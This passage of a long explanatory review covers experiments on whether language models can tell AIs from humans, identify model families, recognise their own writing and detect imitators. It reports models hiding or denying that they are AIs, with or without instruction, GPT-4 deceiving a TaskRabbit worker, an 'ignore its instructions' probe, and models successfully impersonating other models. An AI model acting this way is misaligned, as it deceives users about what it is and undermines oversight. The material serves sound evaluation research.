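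None of this shows that A can detect another AI yet, because B's words were the same in every run. To test that, she runs 200 new chats between A and B and 200 between A and a person using the same name and interface as B. She doesn't tell A about the change of partner, since A could then repeat what she had told it. The comparison rules out a canned response, which would appear equally often with both kinds of partner.

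Colleagues then score the chats without knowing whether A's partner was B or a human. Remarks like "are you even real?" are ambiguous, and a scorer who knew that the partner was a machine might count more of them as recognition. A makes a recognition statement in 100 of the chats with B and 60 of the chats with humans. The likelihood ratio is 1.7, so A's remark depends on its partner to some extent, but A also calls nearly a third of the people bots.

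The name and the instructions probably explain many of those false alarms. To test this, the investigator calls every partner "Guest" and tells A only to have a conversation. The recognition statements fall to 40 with B and 18 with humans. Sensitivity barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.50, while the criterion rises from 0.26 to 1.09, so the old set-up had made A more likely to call its partner a bot but no better at distinguishing bots from humans.

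Laubrock used the same logic in reverse. He told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in a study were by AIs, which should shift the criterion but not sensitivity. For an ideal judge, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. A judge who uses this information is reasoning correctly, but the verdicts then depend on the instructions as well as the text.

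People can also give cues without meaning to. Terrace found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the signs they hoped to see. The investigator's own questions could also prompt A, so she doesn't ask it outright whether its partner is an AI. An experiment that does ask should put the question both ways. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to a question about a short story, one by a human and one by GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI's or the human's. The longer answer was usually the AI's, so GPT-4 would have seemed modestly able to identify AI answers if it had been asked only for those. It also favoured whichever answer came first, so an experiment should vary the order too.

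B had said that it does not have weekends, and in other chats it calls itself an AI outright. To rule out that A was only repeating what B had told it, the investigator now instructs B not to mention what it is and repeats the chats with B. The count with B falls from 40 to 26, compared with 18 with humans, and d′ drops to 0.21.

Finally, she matches topic, length and typing style. Her human volunteers had talked about their gardens in short, misspelt lines, while B wrote tidy paragraphs about travel, so A might have been reacting to the subject or the length. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers were longer than people's and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers no longer stood out for their length, but still did for their dense punctuation and lack of errors. A researcher can narrow such gaps by instructing the AI partner to write more like a person. *Socially fluent AI decouples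 conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used prompts that asked for contractions, hesitation, self-correction and the occasional slip.

A partner's writing style can greatly affect whether a judge thinks it is human. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people exchanged descriptions in a game, some of them with GPT-5. Only 12% of GPT-5's partners believed it was human, but 59% did when the prompt asked it for short descriptions and analogies. Human partners were judged human 84% of the time. Many of the players who identified the default version had therefore probably recognised a way of writing that AIs often use and can easily drop.

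With all of this matched, A makes a recognition statement in 20 chats with B and 16 with humans.

| Invented test of A | With B (of 200) | With humans (of 200) | Likelihood ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original name and instructions | 100 | 60 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| Neutral name and instructions | 40 | 18 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| B no longer discloses what it is | 26 | 18 | 1.4 | 0.21 |
| Topic, length and style also matched | 20 | 16 | 1.25 | 0.12 |

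The final rates are Bot X's, and 200 chats of each kind are too few to show that they differ. The investigator would need about 3,200 chats of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between rates of 10% and 8%. A few dozen of each would be enough for a gap like Bot Y's.

With a neutral name and instructions, A called its partner a bot more than twice as often when the partner was B, and with 200 chats of each kind that gap is hard to put down to chance. This counts as detection by the definition used so far, even though most of it seems to have come from B's own disclosures. Matching the chats on topic and length guards against accidents of the set-up, while matching them on style shows what A's verdict depended on. Perfect matching would remove every clue A could have used, so it could not show that A never detected anything.

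The operator's instructions and B's line about weekends both made the posted remark more likely. A could have said the same thing to a night-shift nurse who typed that she doesn't have weekends.

### When only the log survives

Nobody can run these tests any more on older chatbots or on models that their developers have withdrawn. A reader can still check the log itself, starting with whether it is complete and genuine and includes the instructions. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the site TaskRabbit, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using the site. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot check for other hints.

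If the instructions are there, the reader can check them for a name or description that reveals what the partner is. If A calls B a bot just after B has disclosed it, A may only be repeating the disclosure, which is impossible if the accusation came first. A full log also shows whether A made the same accusation at other points, contradicted it, or later treated B as a person. When the program's rules or database survive, as they partly do for ELIZA and PARRY, they can reveal a stored line and what triggers it.

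The reasons A gives in the log are weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues asked their models to explain each verdict, and "too smooth" was among the most common reasons. Models that gave this reason were right more often than average on AI portraits and far less often than average on real photographs. We would expect this if models mostly gave the reason when they answered "AI". If A says that B's replies are suspiciously tidy, we would need to know how often A says the same about people's replies.

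When the log doesn't reveal what B was, the reader has to judge that from the text as well. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave students transcripts in which an earlier participant had questioned a human or an AI. The students were right about which it was 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original questioners. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, since the questioners were volunteers from social media. But the students also couldn't ask follow-up questions or see how quickly the replies came.

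The students did worse on longer transcripts, even though these contain more evidence. Rathi and colleagues suspect that the questioners ended conversations early once they felt sure, so the short transcripts had the most telling answers. Posted chatbot logs may have a similar bias if people stop the conversation, or crop the screenshot, right after the line that amused them.

One genuine log is enough to show that a system can do something, but this one shows only that A can produce the sentence "you must be a bot too", which any language model can. If someone picked the chat at random and B was an AI, the 95% confidence interval for A's hit rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, and the chat puts no limit on the false-alarm rate. If someone picked the chat because of the accusation, it shows only that the hit rate isn't zero.

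## Can current models tell an AI from a human?

We can't tell from a single log how often a model would mistake a person for an AI, but experimenters can measure this by including both human and AI interlocutors. In experiments so far, models have performed anywhere from worse than guessing to better than people. Some of this variation comes from the age of the models, and much of it from how the experimenters set the task.

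### Reading other people's conversations

Rathi and colleagues, whose student readers did no better than guessing, also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models read 500 transcripts of Turing tests, in which a person had questioned a human or a machine to find out which it was. GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time and GPT-4 36.4%. Both always identified ELIZA as a machine, but they judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people.

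Accuracy rose to 58% when the researchers showed transcripts in series, perhaps because a judge could then compare them. Statistical detectors, which score features such as how predictable a text is, reached 62% to 69%, so the transcripts contained evidence that the two GPT models had failed to use.

An accuracy of 36% suggests that GPT-4 took AIs for humans and humans for AIs, but it could also come from a bias towards answering "human". If most of the transcripts feature AIs, a judge that rarely answers "AI" will usually be wrong, even if it gives that answer more often for AIs than for people. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and reported separate figures for AI and human witnesses, the parties being questioned. In it, 111 students played 616 rounds of up to five minutes, 395 with an AI witness and 221 with a human one. The AI was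 either ELIZA or GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. GPT-4o and another 50 participants from the same population then read a sample of the transcripts. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Said "AI" of AIs | Said "AI" of humans | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students asking the questions | 60% | 29% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Students reading transcripts | 53% | 27% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
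| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 25% | 8% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

GPT-4o was about as sensitive as the students. It scored only 49% because it called 81% of the witnesses human. If it had favoured neither answer, it would have scored about 64% with the same sensitivity, the same as the students who asked the questions.

This average overstates how well GPT-4o detects AIs, however, because ELIZA was so easy to spot. GPT-4o answered "AI" for 84% of the ELIZA transcripts. Another AI witness was prompted to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. GPT-4o identified it as an AI only 5% of the time, less often than it mistook real humans for AIs, which gives a d′ of about −0.24. The student readers did even worse, at about −0.38. One student was completely certain that this witness was human because it had written "hbu" and "prob".

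### Seven models ask their own questions

*When machines judge humanness* let seven models question a hidden participant themselves, rather than judge a transcript of someone else's questions. The models, which included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Each could ask up to ten questions before giving a verdict, a probability and its reasons. Across 238 tests and 1,714 questions, the models correctly identified an AI only three times.

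*KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026), a German news report, counts those three successes out of all 238 tests, but many of the participants were human. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the relevant total of 98 tests with AI participants. This fits the design, since seven judges, seven models as participants and two versions of the participants' instructions make 98 combinations. The other 140 tests match the 20 human participants, if each faced all seven judges. The hit rate was therefore 3 in 98, or about 3%.

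With a hit rate this low, the judges could have had some sensitivity only if they almost never called a human an AI. Five such mistakes in 140 tests would put the false-alarm rate above the hit rate. The abstract doesn't give the false-alarm rate, only the average probability of being human that the judges assigned, which was 88% for the AIs and 78% for the humans. If the judges always assigned a probability below 50% when they answered "AI", the 78% average is consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to 44%. But on average they rated the AIs as more likely to be human than the actual humans, so their sensitivity was probably negative.

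The AIs in this study were instructed to hide what they were and to communicate as humanly as possible. Some received only these minimal instructions, while others received structured instructions to also keep a consistent personality, give short and varied answers, and make an occasional small mistake. According to Müller, the judges caught 3 of the 49 AIs with minimal instructions (6.1%) and none of those with structured ones. If the type of instructions made no difference, three catches would still split this unevenly about a quarter of the time, so these results don't show that the longer instructions helped.

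The judges' questions may have made it easy for the AIs to pass as human. The most common subjects were feelings (14%), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%), and the judges most often justified their verdicts by how authentic the personality or emotions seemed. A language model can make up a childhood memory about as easily as a person can recall one. When the judges correctly identified an AI, they relied mainly on how structured and uniform its answers were.

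The human participants were also unusual. All 20 belonged to the research group, and they may have written more carefully than most people do when they chat. A judge that treats tidy prose as a sign of AI would then rate them as less human, and rate an AI told to make mistakes as more human.

### Choosing between two answers

Zhao and colleagues found much better performance in October 2026, with their pairs of one human and one AI answer. The answers came from the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain why a character acted as they did. They used eight stories and kept only correct answers, so that a judge couldn't pick out the human by mistakes in the reasoning. This left 119 pairs with an answer by GPT-4 and 120 with one by GPT-5.

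Judges had to identify the AI's answer half the time and the human's answer the other half. Each pair appeared in both orders under both questions, with four judgements for each combination. People and GPT-4 each made 1,904 judgements of the GPT-4 pairs, and people and GPT-5 each made 1,920 judgements of the GPT-5 pairs. Each human judge saw only one pair.

| Judge | Author of the AI answers | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
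|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 got opposite scores on the two questions because it tended to pick the longer answer, which was usually the AI's. It would often have labelled the same text "AI" when asked one question and "human" when asked the other.

GPT-5's verdicts remained accurate under both questions, and it easily outperformed the people who judged the same pairs. Its d′ scores were also close to the maximum. Each pair's d′ came from only four judgements in each order, with a standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%, so even a judge that made no mistakes would score only about 2.56.

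GPT-4 judged only GPT-4's answers and GPT-5 judged only GPT-5's, so their results aren't directly comparable. People found GPT-5's answers harder to spot, so easier material probably doesn't explain its success. But those answers were no longer unusually long, which removed the cue that had misled GPT-4. GPT-5 might also have been responding to its own style, and the experiment didn't test it on answers by Claude or Gemini.

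### Is the evidence there, and does the judge use it?

A judge can fail because the two kinds of text are too alike or because it overlooks the differences. Zhao and colleagues call the presence of distinguishing information in the text encoding, and a judge's use of that information readout. To measure encoding, they scored every answer on twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, redundancy and analytical tone. They then trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to work out which answer in a pair was the human's:

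probability that the first answer is human = σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₁₂Δ₁₂)

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, each w is the regression's fitted weight for that feature, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The regression was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. The texts therefore contained the information needed to tell their authors apart, but GPT-4 failed to use it. However, the regression had an advantage over the judges because it was trained on pairs labelled by author.

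To measure readout, the researchers fitted the same kind of regression to each judge's choices, which gave a second list of weights showing how strongly each feature pulled the judge towards "human" or "AI". They then compared the two lists for overlap, which shows whether the judge relied on the informative features at all, and alignment, which shows whether it also took them as signs of the right author.

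Suppose there were only two features, with true weights of +0.8 for typing errors, which point to a human, and −0.6 for dense punctuation, which points to an AI. A judge with weights of +0.8 and +0.6 uses both features but wrongly treats dense punctuation as a sign of a human. Its overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, the maximum. Its alignment is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1.

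GPT-4's alignment was 0.57 when it looked for the AI and −0.76 when it looked for the human, which again reflects how it treated length. GPT-5's alignment was 0.92 in both cases. It linked dense punctuation and redundancy with AI and typing errors with humans, all good cues.

People's alignment on the same pairs was 0.62 when they were looking for the AI and 0.35 when they were looking for the human. Many still gave weight to length, which had been a useful cue for GPT-4's answers but not for GPT-5's. People who learned to recognise AI writing from an older model may therefore need to learn new cues. Those who often used chatbots did better when looking for the AI, and paid more attention to punctuation and typing errors.

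### Can a judge explain its own verdict?

After each choice, the judge had to describe how it had decided and what had stood out. Zhao and colleagues call a judge's ability to report the features that guided its choices meta-readout. They had GPT-4o note which features each explanation mentioned and whether the judge had taken them as signs of AI or of a human. Two experimenters also coded a tenth of the explanations, and their coding agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The researchers then compared these stated weights with the weights that predicted the judge's choices.

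GPT-5 mentioned many of the features that predicted its choices, with an overlap of 0.61 when looking for the AI and 0.64 when looking for the human, both above chance. But its alignment was only about 0.30, well below that of the people who judged the same pairs. GPT-5 wrote that an analytical tone, high readability and plenty of detail had suggested an AI, but it tended to label answers with these features human.

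Some of this mismatch may come from the measurements. The researchers scored analytical tone by counting certain kinds of words, which may not match how GPT-5 used the phrase, and a regression with twelve features only approximates how a judge decides. But the same problems applied to the human judges, and their explanations still matched their choices better.

GPT-5's explanations still had some basis, since both scores were above chance. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-5 can detect AI answers of this kind, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it can report the reasons for its judgements. If program A in the opening example were GPT-5, its judgement about B might deserve more trust than its explanation of that judgement.

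### Listening to a voice

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, found that AI models were worse than people at telling humans from machines in recorded speech. They recorded people talking to nine voice systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time, in English or Chinese, and mixed these recordings with conversations between humans and with dialogues they made using speech synthesis. Nine AI models that can process audio judged 430 recordings with an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for the people who judged such recordings in an online game.

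| Judge | Said "machine" of voice systems | Said "machine" of synthesised dialogues | Said "machine" of humans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 64% | 30% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 58% | 42% | 63% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 85% | 73% | 89% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-Audio-Preview | 27% | 1% | 4% | 41% |

Two thirds of the 430 recordings contained a machine, so always answering "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models did. SeaLLMs-Audio almost always answered "machine" and had the second-highest accuracy, although it gave that answer slightly more often for humans than for the voice systems.

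GPT-4o-Audio-Preview leaned strongly the other way, towards answering "human". Its accuracy was among the lowest, but its d′ for telling voice systems from humans was about 1.20, compared with 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, and 1.51 for people. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview's estimate rests on only five false alarms, and the model missed nearly all of the synthesised dialogues. Still, its low accuracy was due more to this leaning than to an inability to tell voice systems from humans.

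Li and colleagues then trained one of the nine models, Qwen2.5-Omni, to rate a recording on 18 qualities, such as rhythm, emotion and excessive politeness. A simple classifier used the ratings to decide whether the speaker was a human or an AI. Accuracy rose from 42% to 96%, so the recordings contained plenty of information that the untrained model hadn't used.

A trained judge can also learn accidental differences, such as recording quality. Many of the human conversations came from existing collections, whereas the researchers recorded the voice systems in a studio. They evened out the volume and pauses to reduce this problem. The judge also did well on new material, including noisy telephone calls between people, so recording quality is unlikely to explain all of its success.

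### Why the results differ so much

Newer models may be better judges. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 in the same kind of test, and the seven models that did so badly as questioners all came out before GPT-5. But we can't attribute the whole improvement to the model, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Those seven models judged one participant at a time, and the AIs they questioned were pretending to be human, whereas GPT-5 chose between two answers and its opponent didn't try to seem human.

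Choosing from a pair removes the bias towards "human" that lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, because a judge that thinks both answers look human must still pick the one that looks less so. The second answer also adds evidence. In the standard model of signal detection, a judge with GPT-4o's d′ of 0.73 for single transcripts would choose correctly in about 70% of pairs, even though only 49% of GPT-4o's actual verdicts were right. Under the same model, we should divide a d′ from paired answers by √2 before comparing it with one from single verdicts. GPT-5's 2.09 then becomes about 1.5, though this may be an underestimate because of the low ceiling on its score.

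A chatbot in a conversation faces the harder version of this task. It has only one interlocutor, nobody has told it that the other party is equally likely to be an AI or a human, and it may have no reason to consider the question. GPT-5's result shows that it can use the evidence when a researcher asks it to, but not how often it would notice or mention an AI while helping with something else, such as weekend plans.

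How often an AI passes for a human depends heavily on its instructions. In the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues, student readers took GPT-4o for a human 30% of the time when its prompt told it little more than to persuade the questioner that it was human. A prompt for informal writing with mistakes raised this to 84%. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models did much worse in a Turing test without a prompt that gave them a persona. Two ordinary assistants connected to each other usually have no such prompt, so their style should be easier to recognise than that of the AIs in most of these experiments.

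It is less clear whether asking questions helps. In Rathi and colleagues' first study, questioners led readers by 16 percentage points, but the two groups came from different populations. When the researchers drew both groups from the same population, the lead shrank to 4 points, which could easily have been chance. Judges in the seven-model experiment could ask questions but didn't also read transcripts, so the results can't show whether the questions helped.

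The text tests also used older models, the newest judge being the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Kim and colleagues' portrait test includes much newer models, but telling a generated face from a photograph is a different task from recognising an AI by its conversation.

### Why not simply ask?

A chatbot could ask whether it is talking to an AI, but this works only if AIs admit to being AIs. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures whether they do, using questions that people wrote or spoke. The researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries a situation, such as a chat with customer service or a match on a dating site, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked this directly. Others asked whether the other party was married, suggested a video call, or told it to ignore its instructions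 and provide a pancake recipe.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The models were not told whether to admit or deny being an AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86% and GPT-4o only 13%, and the lowest rate was 8%. Rates for six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, so whether a chatbot gets an admission might depend on how it asks.

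An operator can also stop most models from admitting that they are AIs. With no assigned role, the models that disclosed this most often did so 75% to 91% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model never to say that it was an AI, the rate for these models fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models on tasks they could do better by passing as human. All eight hid that they were AIs when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human even when they had no instructions about it.

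An admission of being an AI is therefore much better evidence than the lack of one. Suppose that one person in 100 answers "yes, I'm an AI" as a joke, and that the interlocutor is as likely to be an AI as a human. If AIs of this kind admit it 90% of the time, a reply without an admission lowers the probability that the interlocutor is an AI from 50% to 9%. If their operators have told them not to admit it and they do so only 5% of the time, such a reply lowers the probability only to 49%.

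Recognition is easier when two assistants, A and B, have no special instructions. If A asks B whether it is an AI, B will probably say yes. A can then say quite reliably that B is an AI too, though it would only be repeating B's answer.

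## Can a model recognise its own kind or name the other model?

A chatbot that tells its partner "you must be Claude as well" is making a narrower claim than one that says "you must be a bot too". Researchers test such claims by showing a model texts by several AIs and asking which AI wrote each one, or by letting the model question a partner that may be a copy of itself. Many models seem good at recognising their own kind, but some of them give the same answer about almost every text or partner.

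### Which family wrote this?

Choi and colleagues tested nine models, two each from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama families and one from Mistral. Each model responded to 100 items from each of six datasets, which covered mathematics, coding, news summaries, general conversation, moral situations and elections. The same nine models then read the responses one at a time and chose each one's family from a list of five, or answered "Cannot Identify". The prompt told them what to look at, such as reasoning steps or word choice.

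The researchers concluded that models reliably identify members of their own family, often with more than 90% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, for example, correctly attributed 95% of its own mathematics solutions and 94% of o4-mini's to the GPT family. For models outside that family, it named the correct family for no more than 6% of any one model's solutions.

Both results could come from a judge answering "GPT" every time, which would make it right about every GPT response and wrong about all others.

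### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy on the responses of one family is also called recall. To find out whether a judge gives the same answer too freely, we also need its precision, which is how often that answer is right. For a judge that is looking for GPT:

recall = correct "GPT" answers / all responses by GPT models

precision = correct "GPT" answers / all "GPT" answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

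The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Suppose a judge reads 100 responses by each of the nine models and always answers "GPT". It finds all 200 responses by the two GPT models, so its recall is 100%. But only 200 of its 900 answers are correct, so its precision is 22% and its F1 is 0.36. A judge that always answers "Mistral" scores only 0.20, because one of the nine models is from Mistral.

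The F1 scores that Choi and colleagues report for judges identifying their own family are close to these values.

| Family of the judge | F1 for its own family, lowest to highest of six datasets | F1 from always naming its own family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Claude | 0.27 to 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Llama | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.20 |

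The researchers cite the GPT models' F1 of 0.37 on mathematics as an example of strong self-recognition, but a judge could have scored 0.36 without reading the solutions.

A judge can reach the same F1 in different ways, so the match alone doesn't prove that the models kept giving the same answer. But F1 and accuracy together show roughly how often they did. The two Llama models named Llama for about 99% of the news summaries by Llama models, but their F1 was 0.36, which is possible only if they also named Llama for about 98% or more of the summaries by other families. On moral situations, the Mistral model recognised 99% of its own responses and attributed at least 95% of the others to Mistral too. None of these three models can have been answering "Cannot Identify" for the other families, because that would have kept precision high.

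This reconstruction is most reliable where accuracy is close to 100%. Some of the Mistral model's other F1 scores are too high to be consistent with its accuracy, perhaps because the researchers left out answers that named no family.

In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had summarised a news story about a protest in Ferguson, Missouri. Llama 3.3 attributed the summary to Llama because it was concise, formal and clear, which would be true of most competent summaries. Llama 3.3 gave the same answer for nearly every summary it read, though Choi and colleagues describe this mistake as a failure to notice the right cues. DeepSeek R1 correctly named Claude and gave a plausible reason, the summary's extreme formality and academic phrasing, but it recognised only 19% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries.

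The researchers also shuffled the answer options for four of the judges, and the scores hardly changed. This rules out a preference for the first option, which was originally GPT, but not a preference for a particular name, since a judge could pick "GPT" wherever it appeared.

A model judging who wrote a text sometimes names another model more often than itself. DeepSeek V3 correctly named GPT for more than 90% of the summaries by GPT models, but recognised only 4% of its own.

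### What the judges could tell apart

Some judges did tell model families apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed 85% of the coding solutions by the two Claude models to Claude. It attributed 63% of the solutions by the two GPT models to GPT, so it attributed at most 37% of them to Claude. A general bias towards answering "Claude" can't produce that gap. But Sonnet hardly ever recognised code by DeepSeek or Llama, and Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed only 28% of the Claude solutions to Claude.

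A judge may be better at identifying models that came out before its training data ended, since it could plausibly have learned their style from text on the web. Choi and colleagues found that judges were right about 33.8% of the time for these models and 14.9% of the time for later ones. But the two figures come from different mixes of judges. According to the published dates, all nine models came out after the training data of GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models ended, so these three judges could count only towards the lower figure. They were rarely right about any family but their own.

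A fairer comparison keeps the judges and the model family the same. Averaged over the six datasets, the Claude and DeepSeek judges recognised GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, about 44% of the time. They recognised o4-mini, which came out after all their training data ended, about 35% of the time. This gap is about half as large as the earlier one, and some of it may come from differences in how the two GPT models write.

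Naming the exact model was harder still. Sonnet saw code by four models and named the right one between 0% and 26% of the time. It reportedly chose the right size category for Haiku 75% of the time, but the researchers list Haiku's size as unknown, so it is unclear which answer counted as right.

In a separate test, the judges talked to the other model for up to three turns. They knew it was an AI but were told not to ask which one. Each pair had 20 conversations, and after each one the judge chose among six model families. The researchers report the chance that at least one of k conversations led to a correct answer, which rises with k even if the judge is guessing. A judge picking families at random would be right at least once in ten conversations about 84% of the time, but the reported rates stayed below 40%.

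A judge can do worse than random guessing on this measure by always giving the same answer. If it always says "GPT", it is right in all ten conversations with a GPT model and in none with any other model, so extra attempts don't help. The low rates therefore suggest that the judges were repeating the same answer here too. Most did somewhat better after more turns of conversation, but the GPT and Claude judges did not improve consistently.

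### Can a model recognise its own writing?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own outputs. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could, to some extent, distinguish their own outputs from those of humans and other models. Further training made them very good at it, and models that recognised their own answers better also tended to prefer them. A model used to grade other models may therefore favour its own answers. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. Their models chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it, so a model that rates its own answers highest could seem to recognise them. Laine and colleagues found mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

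A model taking a self-recognition test normally has no memory of writing the text, so it has to judge whether the text is the kind of thing it would write. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution". Random guessing would score 50% on its 600 self-recognition questions.

The answering habit also appears in *Know Thyself?* (2025), which showed ten models texts written by the same ten models and asked each whether a text was its own. Only one text in ten was, so always answering "no" would score 90%. Most models scored below that, often because they labelled a large share of the other models' texts as their own.

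The same models also had to name each text's author, and did about as well as chance. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the attributions for 100-word texts and 97.7% for 500-word texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, which gives it a recall of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18. It would therefore identify another copy of itself correctly, but it would also identify Claude as GPT-4.1.

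These failures occur even though models don't all write alike. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which calls self-recognition contested, notes that trained classifiers can attribute a text to the model that wrote it with high accuracy. As with GPT-4 in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the text contains evidence that the judging model uses poorly, although the classifiers again had the advantage of labelled examples.

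Models do better when they have something to compare. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story, had a model change part of it, and asked the model that wrote it which part had changed. Across 36,000 stories, six models found the altered part more often than chance, although their success depended heavily on which model had made the change. The rest of the story gave each model a sample of its own writing to compare against. But a reader unfamiliar with either model's work might also notice a change of style, so a model can succeed without knowing which style is its own.

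Some models may also recognise their own messages within a conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open models had different activations for their own messages than for other messages, and that no model without this difference could recognise its own messages.

### Questioning a possible copy

In the live interrogation described in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, a questioner has to decide whether its partner is another copy of itself or a different model that is imitating it. Each possibility has a probability of one half. If the questioner does no better than chance, or beats it by no more than a small margin that the researchers set beforehand, the imitator passes. The questioner's advantage over chance is

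advantage = ½ × (share of copies accepted − share of imitators accepted)

A questioner that accepts everyone, copies included, has an advantage of zero, so accepting everyone can't inflate this score the way it inflated own-family accuracy.

The researchers ran 2,160 of these tests with nine models available in April 2026. A questioner could send up to 40 messages before deciding. The table shows how often three of the strongest models decided that their partner was a copy.

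| Questioner | Another copy | GPT-5.4 imitating it | Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it | Claude Opus 4.6 imitating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | – | 2 of 38 | 1 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 28 of 40 | – | 17 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 | – |

How well Opus recognises its own kind depends on which other model it might be talking to. It recognised 39 of its 40 copies, but it also accepted GPT-5.4 as a copy every time, so its advantage against this imitator was slightly below zero. It did much better against Gemini, with an advantage of 0.26, which means that it would be right about 76% of the time.

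GPT-5.4, by contrast, rejected nearly every imitator, but also 32 of the 39 copies of itself it met. When the researchers reworded the instructions, it rejected all 19 copies. It was still the best imitator of the nine models, passing as a copy of its questioner 91% of the time.

The smallest model, Ministral 8B, accepted all 25 of its copies but also 23 of 25 imitations by Qwen3 32B. Averaged over all opponents, Gemini was right 81% of the time, Opus 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. The other six models scored between 45% and 58%, where 50% is chance.

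In another version, the questioner had to decide whether its partner was a particular third model. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted between 83% and 96% of the imitators as genuine, depending on the imitator, while Gemini accepted at most 3%. DeepSeek also failed to distinguish better imitators from worse ones. If it claimed to recognise another model, that would therefore be weak evidence that it was right.

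### What the questioners relied on

The researchers sorted the questions by type, including those from tests in which the imitator could talk to its target beforehand. Among conversations with questions that fitted their categories, 88.5% included at least one about identity, style or behaviour. For example, a questioner might ask its partner what it liked about being an AI, or have it complete a sentence. In 62.6%, the questioner asked about subjects such as mathematics, logic, science or coding, but only 7.2% used questions of this kind alone.

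To test how much the style mattered, the researchers told questioners to ignore it and anything the partner said about its identity, and to set at least one substantive task. Opus still accepted all 25 of its copies, but also 24 of 25 imitations by Gemini. Qwen3 32B fooled it 18 times, up from once in 25 attempts before the change. When the researchers also asked for the hardest tasks that Opus could check, Qwen's successes fell to 10. Opus had therefore relied largely on how its partners wrote and described themselves, which are the easiest things for an imitator to change.

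Longer conversations helped the stronger questioners. In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of turns, Opus caught 40% of Gemini's imitations after one turn and 90% after three or more. In the main test, where Opus decided when to stop, it caught only 55%, perhaps because it sometimes stopped too early.

An imitator can also prepare by talking to the model it will imitate. One exchange with a real Opus was enough to make Gemini's imitation almost impossible for Opus to detect. Preparation made some other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated what it had seen.

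One transcript shows how a questioner can reach the wrong verdict. Gemini was imitating Opus, and the real Opus asked whether it was performing "Claude-ness" more than it normally would. Gemini admitted that being tested made it exaggerate its quirks, and cited its own earlier sentence about ozone and Dostoevsky as an example. Opus found this admission impressive and wrote that it was exactly what it would expect from a reflective Claude. Opus added that the answers fitted Claude so well that they almost made it more suspicious, but it still decided that its partner was a copy of itself.

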